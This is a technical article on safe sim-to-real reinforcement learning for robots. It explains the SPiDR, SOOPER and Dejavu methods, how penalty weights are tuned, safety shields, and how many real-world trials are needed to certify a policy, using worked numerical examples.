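Suppose a bold policy has a simulated reward of 150 with a possible error of 60, and a cautious one has a simulated reward of 130 with a possible error of 10. The bold policy's real reward is between 90 and 210, and the cautious policy's is between 120 and 140. The cautious policy has the better worst case, but the bold one could do much better. The cautious policy is the better choice because training favours policies whose errors make them look good in simulation, as it did in the robot-hand experiments by Yu and colleagues.

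Sometimes the penalty steers the policy away from states that offer little reward anyway. In one run of a four-legged robot that As and colleagues show frame by frame, the simulators' disagreement was 0.2 or less at six of the eight marked moments. It rose to 0.66 and 0.86 at the other two, when the robot was becoming unstable. A robot about to fall over won't earn much, so avoiding those moments sacrifices almost no reward. The pole swing-up task is a counterexample, because the disagreement peaks near the upright position that the policy has to reach.

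### Results on two physical robots

The best evidence that caution can reduce performance only slightly comes from SPiDR's tests on two physical robots, the race car and a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The Go1 had to follow randomly chosen commands to move forwards, move sideways or turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint entered the outermost 25% of its range. Large joint movements can make the legs hit each other, which can damage the robot or make it fall.

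As and colleagues trained policies from five random seeds, entirely in simulation, and compared them with policies trained by ordinary domain randomisation:

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| SPiDR's real cost | Within budget | Within budget |
| Real cost with ordinary randomisation | 6.2 times SPiDR's, over budget | 26.1 times SPiDR's, over budget |
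| Real reward | Higher with SPiDR | Similar loss from simulation to reality with both methods |

The policies trained with ordinary randomisation had met both constraints in simulation. The Go1 result also held when PPO, another common learning algorithm, replaced SAC. SPiDR again met the constraint on the real robot, while ordinary randomisation met it only in simulation.

On the race car, the cautious policy was slower but earned more. As and colleagues explain that the car trained by ordinary randomisation often overshot its goal. The reward function shows why this is so expensive. If D_t is the distance to the goal after step t, the rewards for getting closer add up to

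$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(D_{t-1} - D_t) = D_0 - D_T$$

A car that starts 2 m from the goal can earn a reward of at most 2 for progress, however fast it drives. It also earns a bonus of 1 for every step it spends within 0.3 m of the goal, so most of its reward depends on arriving and staying there.

Suppose a run lasts 250 steps. A slow car that arrives at step 100 and stops collects about 150 bonuses. In simulation, a fast car arrives at step 60, stops, and collects about 190. On the real floor its tyres slip, so it crosses the goal area in 10 steps, turns round, and gets back at step 140, for a total of about 120. Training in simulation selects the fast car for 40 extra bonuses that it can't collect on the real floor.

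This advantage comes from the task as well as the penalty. If the reward were for crossing a finish line as soon as possible, overshooting wouldn't matter and the slower car would probably earn less.

Caution did not raise the reward on the Go1 or visibly lower it. As and colleagues published 75 videos of the real robot and saw no noticeable loss of walking quality. SPiDR completed all ten trials without a fall, which is encouraging but still consistent with a policy that falls in up to about 26% of runs.

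The researchers also tested RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman that trains in a single simulator and makes its estimates of reward and cost pessimistic. With its default settings, it followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, which shows that a method designed for safety can still produce a robot that can't walk. SPiDR did much better, but As and colleagues suspect that RAMU failed mainly because it had no domain randomisation, and they note that a designer could combine the two. The result is therefore weak evidence about how RAMU's kind of pessimism compares with SPiDR's.

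### Where caution lost reward in simulation

SPiDR always stayed within budget in the six simulated tasks. As and colleagues also compared its reward in these tasks with the best that a policy could achieve in the test simulator. They call it competitive for the race car, the humanoid, the four-legged runner and the two-legged walker, but don't say the same about the pole swing-up or the hazard-avoidance task. SPiDR and RAMU earned similar rewards in the pole task and the three walking and running tasks, while SPiDR earned much more on the race car.

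The earlier pole-balancing test showed that a weight high enough for safety can reduce reward somewhat. In another test of that task, the researchers paired PPO with Sauté RL, which tracks the accumulated cost and lowers the reward once that cost exceeds the budget. They tried weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 1. The policy broke its constraint at 0 and met it at 1, with only a small loss of reward.

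Adding more simulators to the ensemble had little effect on reward. The formula for the variance helps to explain this. With n simulators, the average of the estimated variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[v_n] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\, v_\infty$$

where v_∞ is the variance in an unlimited ensemble. Two simulators give half of the full penalty on average, eight give 87.5%, and 128 give 99.2%. Going from 2 to 8 therefore makes the policy much more cautious, but going from 8 to 128 hardly changes the average penalty. This fits the earlier result that eight members were enough for safety.

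These rewards are good, but a safe method can achieve higher ones. Tangri and Calliess independently tested SPiDR on three other simulated tasks and also found that it was safe but achieved lower rewards than their own method, which uses data from the real system.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The right weight λ depends on the robot, so a value that worked on one does not indicate what will work on another. The weights that As and colleagues tried were 45, 55, 60 and 65 on the real car, but no higher than 0.1 on the Go1. These values differ by a factor of at least 450 because the variance depends on the units, the number of state components, and how widely the designer randomises the simulators.

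Their procedure starts with a high λ, at which the typical penalty λv is about 1 per step, and then lowers λ in trials on the real system until the measured cost is close to the budget.

Starting high makes sense because a higher weight can only remove policies from the feasible set. But policies drop out at different weights, so for the procedure to work, a safe and useful policy has to outlast every unsafe one. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has these choices, listed from the highest simulated reward to the lowest:

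| Policy | Simulated cost | Total disagreement | Drops out above λ | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Medium | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Slow | 2 | 0.5 | 16 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | Never | 0 |

At λ = 2, training picks the fast policy, which is unsafe, so the weight is too low. Between 3 and 5 it picks the medium policy, and between 5 and 16 the slow one. Above 16, the only option left is to stay parked. If the car starts out moving and can't avoid all disagreement, that option is gone too and the set is empty, as it was on the IcyLake grid.

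There could also be a shortcut over a wet patch that every simulator models as dry. It has a real cost of 14, but its simulated cost is 8 and its disagreement is only 0.1, so it drops out only above λ = 20. Every λ that removes the shortcut also removes the slow policy. If the shortcut also has more reward than the slow policy, lowering λ from 25 to 18 raises the real cost from 0 to 14, so lowering λ gradually can still make the real cost jump.

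This matters for the claim that SPiDR is zero-shot. As and colleagues argue that if the starting weight is large enough, the first deployment is safe, and later trials only improve performance. That is fair for the first deployment if the designer already knows roughly how accurate the simulator is. The rule λv ≈ 1 can't provide this knowledge, because it matches the penalty to the size of the cost regardless of the real error.

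The later deployments differ because each lower weight produces a new policy that nobody has yet run on the real machine. Training uses only simulated data, but the designer uses real measurements to choose the final weight. Calling the whole procedure zero-shot would therefore be misleading, and "zero-shot training with real-world tuning" describes it better.

Stopping when the measured cost is close to the budget is also risky, because an average over a handful of trials is noisy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 4. A policy with a true expected cost of 10.5 then has a 39% chance of averaging 10 or less over five trials. Trying more weights increases the chance of accepting an unsafe policy by luck.

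### When caution is useless or dangerous

A policy that does nothing often satisfies a safety constraint. On their project page, As and colleagues ask whether the caution their method adds might leave a robot that is safe but doesn't solve its task. They answer by plotting reward against cost. A parked car would look perfect on cost alone, but the plot would also show its low reward.

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which tested driving policies on a full-size vehicle, calls this failure "stagnation". The vehicle stays safe but runs out of time because it is indecisive or too cautious, and the trial doesn't count as a success. In the hardest scenario for one policy, a safety driver had to intervene in 16 of 20 trials. The policy succeeded in 2 trials, and in the other 2 the car didn't finish but needed no intervention.

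Preventing accidents doesn't necessarily help a robot complete more tasks. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested an indoor robot with and without a shield, a safety module that overrides risky actions. Over 18 episodes, the shield cut the collision rate from 27.8% to zero, while the success rate stayed at 61.1%. The shield was active in only 7.8% of steps. If an episode with a collision counts as a failure, the shield replaced about five crashes with unfinished trips.

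For some machines, doing nothing is unsafe. If the tilting robot from earlier starts at a tilt of 1 and applies no control, it passes the limit of 10 on step 13, although active control could have kept it upright forever. A walking humanoid, a drone in flight and a car on a motorway have the same problem.

A penalty on disagreement can make this worse because it favours gentle control in tasks like the pole swing-up. Gentle control suits a car that can coast to a stop, but an unstable robot may need a hard push to avoid falling.

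Pessimistic estimates during learning don't solve the problem either. *COP-Q* (2026) counted falls over 1,000 test episodes for each of four types of walking or hopping robot. Under a baseline that used deliberately low value estimates, one robot fell about 19 times and another about 970. The paper finds that such estimates slowed learning, and a robot has to learn to balance before it can be safe. Differences between methods were largest for the humanoid and smaller for the four-legged robot, whose body is inherently more stable.

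If no policy meets the penalised constraint, a designer who deploys the one with the lowest penalised cost has no guarantee that it is safe. When the penalty is at least as large as the true error, the policy's real cost is at most its penalised cost, but the penalised cost is over the budget, so the real cost may be too.

It may not even be the safest choice. Suppose a robot with a budget of 5 has started to tip over, and it can either push hard to recover or let itself fall:

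| Policy | Simulated cost | Penalty | Penalised cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Fall | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Neither policy meets the penalised constraint. Falling has the lower penalised cost because the simulators give similar predictions of how a robot falls. Recovery is safe in reality, but a designer who looks only at the penalised cost would choose the policy that falls.

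### What to measure before accepting a policy

Simulation can help to choose which policies to test, but it is a poor guide to how often they will be unsafe. *MANIGUARD* (2026) ran three robot-arm policies in matching simulated and real scenes, with 30 runs for each of 12 combinations of policy and conditions. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for safety violation rates. The same kinds of accident happened in both settings, such as knocking an object over while opening a drawer. Chance accounts for some of the mismatch in violation rates, since a true rate of 10% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points over 30 runs, but a designer still couldn't have used the simulated rates to predict the real ones.

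Before accepting a conservative policy, a user should therefore measure at least the following:

- **The real cost, with a margin for chance.** If the budget is 10 and the measured standard deviation is 4, the average has to be 6.2 or less over five trials, or 7.7 or less over ten, for 95% confidence that the expected cost is within budget. This calculation assumes that costs follow roughly a bell curve.
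- **Rare accidents.** A policy that has a crash costing 100 in 12% of runs has an expected cost of at least 12, but five trials will include no crash 53% of the time, and ten trials 28% of the time. A small test can't rule out such a policy, however low the measured average.
- **Task success.** The comparison should include a policy that does nothing and whatever controller the machine uses now. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, likewise recommends reporting safety and task performance together, so that overly cautious models can't hide behind a high rate of refusals.
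- **The simulated cost and the penalty separately.** They show whether a policy failed because it is costly in simulation or because the simulators disagree about it.
- **The fallback behaviour.** If the policy responds to uncertainty by slowing down or stopping, the user should check that the machine is safe when it does so, including from a moving start.

Tests need safeguards because the policy may be unsafe. The driving trials in *Sim2Real-AD* had a trained safety driver on board, and every intervention to prevent a collision or a traffic violation counted as a safety violation. Otherwise, a policy could appear safe only because the driver kept intervening.

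## Restoring feasibility with better simulators and real-world data

Real trials test a finished policy and also show where the simulator is wrong. Correcting those errors can shrink the penalty and bring rejected policies back within the safety budget.

### What measurement can restore

Suppose a designer knows only that the race car's throttle parameter is between 0.1 and 0.9, then measures it more carefully and narrows the range to 0.4–0.6. If the car's next state changes in proportion to the parameter, the variance of the simulators' predictions falls by a factor of 16, which reduces a penalty of 16 to 1. If a policy's simulated cost stays at 4, its penalised cost falls from 20 to 5, which is within a budget of 10.

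Narrowing the range can also accidentally remove protection. The penalty on disagreement about the throttle also kept the car slow enough to depend less on the tyre forces missing from the simulators. Once the designer knows the throttle setting, that disagreement and its penalty disappear, but the simulators still leave out the tyre forces. A designer who measures one parameter should therefore check again whether λ is large enough for the remaining errors.

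Measurement can also restore the feasibility of a constraint that must hold at every step. The tilting robot regained a safe interval when the designer knew its error exactly, but approximate knowledge can be enough. If tests show that the error is always between 0.8 and 1.0, the robot can stay between −9 and 0 forever, because its controller can plan for an error of 0.9 and then only has to correct for a difference of at most 0.1.

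The designer can measure the simulator's error in a policy's total cost by running the policy from the same starting point in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that the best simulator for this purpose is the one whose error is most nearly constant, which may not be the most realistic one. If the simulated cost is always 3 too low, the designer can add 3. If the difference averages zero but has a standard deviation of 4, a correction estimated from ten pairs of runs has a standard error of about 1.3. The correction applies only to the policy that produced the data, and collecting the data requires running that policy on the real machine.

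Data can't make the problem feasible if it is infeasible in the real world. In the two-action problem, the cautious action leads to the costly state with a real probability of 0.6, so its real cost is 5.4. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 real trials are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the observed frequency is 0.6, the cost is between 4.95 and 5.85, which certifies the cautious action for a budget of 5.85. More trials narrow the range towards 5.4. After 1,000 trials with the same frequency, the lower end is 5.01, so the cautious action can't meet a budget of 5.0. Similar trials would rule out the bold action, which costs more.

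In that case, the extra data have shown that the refusal was correct. The designer has to change the task itself to make the problem feasible, for example with better brakes, a slower start or a larger budget.

Better measurement can't remove the part of SPiDR's penalty that comes from random noise in the simulators, even when the real problem is feasible. A penalty meant to shrink as more data are collected has to measure only what the designer doesn't know about the real system.

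### Learning on the real machine with a fallback

Wendl and colleagues use such a penalty in SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). SOOPER learns on the real machine and needs a conservative policy that is already safe. During each run, a second policy that is still learning chooses the actions as long as the conservative policy could take over without exceeding the budget.

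The decision depends on Q(s,a), a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and following the conservative policy from then on. SOOPER computes Q in a model learned from real data and adds a penalty to each step:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c_t + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

Here σ_n is the model's uncertainty after n episodes. In practice, it is the standard deviation of the predictions of several neural networks. At step t, the learning policy may take its proposed action only if

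$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i \;+\; \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d$$

The sum on the left is the discounted cost so far. If the proposed action fails this test, the conservative policy takes over for the rest of the run.

Suppose the budget is 10, γ = 0.99, and the car has a discounted cost of 3 after 20 steps. The learning policy proposes an action with Q = 8. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82, the total is 3 + 6.54 = 9.54, which is within the budget, so the car takes the action. That step costs 0.5, which raises the discounted cost so far to 3.41. The learning policy now proposes a faster action with Q = 9, for a total of 10.70, so the conservative policy takes over. This is safe because the test at step 20 checked that enough budget would remain for the conservative policy, and the expected total is at most about 9.54.

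The learning policy trains in the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as this test would fail. SOOPER then gives it a low estimate of the reward that the conservative policy would still earn, so the learning policy gains nothing by triggering the fallback when it could safely do better itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so the real runs collect data on those states.

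These data enlarge the set of policies known to be safe. If the conservative policy has an estimated cost of 4 and an uncertainty penalty of 5, a budget of 10 leaves only 1 unit for trying other actions. Halving the uncertainty reduces the penalty to 2.5 and leaves 3.5 units, so actions that failed the test before can now pass.

The safety theorem makes these assumptions:

- The noise in the real dynamics is Gaussian, or similarly well behaved.
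- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly with the state and action, and the designer knows how fast they can change.
- The dynamics are simple enough to learn from limited data, in a precise sense that also involves a known constant.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the real dynamics stay within the model's error bars in every episode.
- The conservative policy is within budget in every environment that the designer considers possible at the start. From any state, it also costs no more than the best safe policy would.

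Under these assumptions, the probability that the expected cost is within budget in every training episode is at least 1 − δ. Wendl and colleagues also prove that, if the dynamics are simple enough, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

The race car's cost jumps at the edge of the arena, so the experiment on the real car tests the method rather than the theorem. Wendl and colleagues started from a policy trained in a simulator and continued training on the car itself, which made 60 decisions per second. They repeated this with five random seeds. The average reward roughly doubled by the end of training, and the average cost stayed within budget throughout. The published curves are averages over the seeds, so a single seed could still have exceeded the budget.

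In simulation, SOOPER and three other methods started from the same policy on five tasks. Only SOOPER stayed within budget on every task, and it used the conservative policy less and less as training went on.

Another experiment shows that the conservative policy helps with learning as well as safety. A small robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its starting policy had trained on. With a hand-written braking rule as the fallback, the robot stayed safe but learned more slowly. A learning policy that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a good fallback.

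### Testing a candidate on old data

SOOPER lets an unproven policy act for part of a run, whereas Dejavu, Tangri and Calliess's method, checks whether a new policy is safe before it acts on the real machine. A safe incumbent policy runs the machine and records what happens, while training in simulation produces a candidate to replace it. Dejavu then reweights the incumbent's runs to estimate the cost the candidate would have incurred.

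Suppose that in some state the incumbent brakes with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.6. A recorded run in which the incumbent braked there is 1.2 times as likely under the candidate, so later costs in that run count 1.2 times as much. These ratios multiply along the run:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\rho_{0:t}\,c_t\Big], \qquad \rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi(a_i|s_i)}$$

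Here π is the incumbent policy and π̃ is the candidate. The formula doesn't involve a simulator, because every state and cost in the data came from the real machine.

The product of many ratios can become enormous, so Dejavu caps it, at about 2.7 in the experiments. It then computes U_n, an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average reweighted cost after n runs. The candidate passes if

$$U_n + c_{>H} \le d$$

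where c_{>H} is the most that could still be added after the recording stops at step H. At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this allowance is about 37. On the IcyLake grid, with its limit of 1.4, a candidate can therefore pass only if no costs arise after an episode ends.

The bound works like a betting game in which an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, before each run, bets that the reweighted cost will be below the limit. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the gambler loses or breaks even on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. In the experiments, α was 0.01875 for the first test, so the first candidate passed once the stake reached about 53. This guarantee holds however often the designer checks the result, so testing can stop as soon as the candidate passes.

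Dejavu divides a fixed total risk among the later tests. Tangri and Calliess allowed a 7.5% chance that these tests would ever approve an unsafe policy and a 2.5% chance that the starting policy was unsafe. The chance that any deployed policy is unsafe is therefore at most 10%, however many candidates the designer tests.

### Why a poor simulator needs more data

The amount of data a test needs depends mainly on the candidate's slack s, which is roughly the budget minus its real cost. Leaving out c_{>H}, the expected number of real runs is at least

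$$\mathbb{E}[N] \ge 2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{w-d}{s}$$

where w is the largest reweighted cost a run can have. For the simulated running robot, w is about 272 and the limit is 5. With the α of the first test, a candidate with a slack of 4 needs at least 530 runs on average, and one with a slack of 2 needs at least 1,060. Tangri and Calliess allowed 1,024 new runs per test, so a safe candidate close to the limit would often fail. If the costs are very noisy, halving the slack can require up to four times as much data.

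A simulator that underestimates cost reduces the slack. Suppose the budget is 10 and the designer trains a candidate to a simulated cost of 6. If the simulator underestimates the cost by 1, the slack is 3. If it underestimates by 3.5, the slack is 0.5, and the test needs at least six times as many runs. If it underestimates by 5, the candidate is unsafe, and the test approves it with probability at most α. A poor simulator can therefore delay or prevent approval, but it doesn't make an approval less reliable.

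The guarantee requires that the cap on the weights never takes effect, because capping can only lower the estimated cost. The cap did take effect in the experiments, where on average 80% of the weight remained for the running robot, 92% for the navigation task and 98% for IcyLake.

If those shares applied at every step, the cost could be underestimated by up to 20, 8 and about 1.3, compared with cost limits of 5, 8 and 1.4. The lost weight probably builds up late in a run, when discounting reduces its effect, so the true error is likely much smaller. But the proof doesn't strictly cover these experiments.

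### Dejavu compared with other methods

Tangri and Calliess tested four methods on these three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. The "real" environment was a second simulator, in which the agent incurred more cost than in the training simulator. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) trains directly in the "real" environment. HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement), an older method, also tests candidate policies on data from an incumbent policy. In each round, it trains the candidate on a fifth of the data and tests it on the rest.

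| Method | Real steps, running robot | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | 9.6 million | Within its allowed risk | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | None in training | Safe | Lower than Dejavu |
| CPO | 10 million | Often over the limit | Highest overall |
| HCPI | 9.9 million | Safe | Barely improved |

The count for SPiDR leaves out the runs used to try several values of its penalty weight in the real environment. Dejavu needed no such tuning for each task, but it used far more data. Driving 9.6 million steps would take about 44 hours at the race car's 60 steps per second, though for most of that time a safe incumbent would be doing its normal job while it collects the data. Dejavu therefore looks like the better choice for a machine that already runs every day, while SPiDR suits one that has never run.

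Twenty seeds are also a rough check of a 10% risk. Even with no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

### Where the first safe policy comes from

When no policy meets the penalised constraint, As and colleagues suggest learning safely on the real system. But SOOPER and Dejavu both start from a safe policy, and SPiDR is one of the main ways to get one. Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the conservative policies for their simulated transfer tasks. When SPiDR's constraint is infeasible, the designer needs a safe starting policy for these methods but cannot get it from SPiDR.

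*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) explains why some starting point is necessary, using the example of a Mars rover with known dynamics but no information about which ground is safe. Before its first measurement, the rover can't certify any location as safe, so nothing would restrict its first move.

The rover starts with a small area known to be safe and expands it from there. If a location has a certified safety margin of 0.3 and the margin changes by at most 0.5 per metre, every point within 0.6 m is also safe. The rover may enter a new point only if it can also get back. In tests on grids and real Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe locations as an older method, with no violations.

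The problem is less circular than it looks, because the starting policy doesn't have to meet the penalised constraint. SOOPER's theorem only requires the policy to be within budget in every world considered possible, and its penalised cost can be higher than its cost in the worst of those worlds. Suppose a conservative policy has an estimated cost of 4 and a penalty of 8, against a budget of 10. At first, SOOPER lets this policy control every run, which provides data about the states it visits. If the penalty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, it falls below 6 once the data have grown by about 80%, and the learning policy can begin to act.

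If no policy from simulation meets even this weaker requirement, the designer needs a policy from another source. An existing controller is the most direct source, because its real cost can be measured. It must stay within the cost limit on this particular machine, from the same starting states. Confirming this can take many runs. With a limit of 5, γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, Dejavu's betting test needs more than 140 runs to certify even a controller that never incurs any cost, at 97.5% confidence.

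Dejavu also needs the probability of each action the incumbent takes, and the incumbent must have some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. A human driver can't supply those probabilities, and a deterministic controller would need added randomness, which must also be safe.

Recorded data can replace a running controller. Wendl and colleagues trained a conservative policy for the race car on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, and SOOPER then improved it without breaking the constraint. A policy trained in a simulator had collected the data, so the conservative policy still depended on simulation. Logs from human operators would avoid this if they cover the right situations. The designer has to show that a model learned from recorded data is accurate wherever the new policy will go, or that its uncertainty is high where it is inaccurate.

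A hand-written emergency action, such as full braking, needs no training, but it must work from every state in which the learner might use it.

The designer can also verify a trained controller before using it. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) pairs each controller with a region of starting states from which sampled runs give statistical evidence of safety. For a simulated quadrotor, this region was 224 times as large as the one from standard control methods. The evidence applies only to the dynamics that generated the samples, so samples from a simulator don't establish that the controller is safe on the real system.

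A few methods can start from an unsafe policy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the current policy's cost to limit how far each update can go in raising reward. If the starting policy is safe, any later violation stays below a small bound with high probability. An unsafe starting policy's violation shrinks towards that bound. For example, a policy that starts 5 units over its cost budget and loses 10% of the excess at each update is still about 0.6 units over after 20 updates.

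This is harmless in simulation, where Mestres and colleagues trained their policies before running them on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Training on a real machine would mean running the unsafe policies many times. The theorem requires more runs per update as the number of policy parameters grows. With 10,000 parameters and moderate values for the other constants, it requires about 350,000. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

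### Shields that loosen with data

A shield that blocks risky actions can stop the learner from collecting the data that would show those actions to be safe. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a shield that adapts to what the learner observes. It estimates a range for the probability of each outcome and blocks an action if its worst-case risk is too high. For example, if an action's estimated risk is between 5% and 25% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks it. With four times as much data, the range might narrow to between 10% and 20%, and the shield would allow the action.

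But if the shield always blocks the action, the range never narrows. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner choose a random action in 5% of steps, whether or not the shield would allow it. This continues to provide data, but it also means violations still occur during training.

In one simulated task, the learner can take a safe road or a more rewarding but dangerous one. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft task, however, the final policy was unsafe in 7.3% of episodes without the shield and about 8% with it. The learner had found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept it on that route because the alternatives were less familiar.

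### Machines that change after deployment

A real machine also changes with wear and temperature, so a policy may need to keep learning after deployment. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a robot arm in randomised simulators and then continued training on the real arm. They protected the earlier learning with an extra term in the training loss:

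$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{sim}})^2$$

Here θ_i is a parameter of the policy network, θ_i^sim is its value after training in simulation, and F_i measures how much the behaviour learned in simulation depends on it. The weight β sets how closely important parameters stay to their simulation values, while unimportant ones can adapt freely. Josifovski and colleagues report that the policy adapted to the arm's current dynamics without losing its general skill.

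To make real-world training safer, they cut the cost limit to a tenth of its value in simulation. Tightening any cost limit could leave no feasible policy. Their method has no fallback policy and no test before each update, so it reduces the risk without guaranteeing safety.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) notes that little research combines safety with continual learning. The guarantees for SOOPER and Dejavu assume that the real dynamics stay the same. SOOPER keeps only the models consistent with all its past data, so after a tyre wears down, it may have ruled out the correct one. Dejavu could approve a candidate based on runs that the machine would no longer produce. A designer who expects such changes has to discard old data or widen the error bars again, and either can shrink the feasible set.
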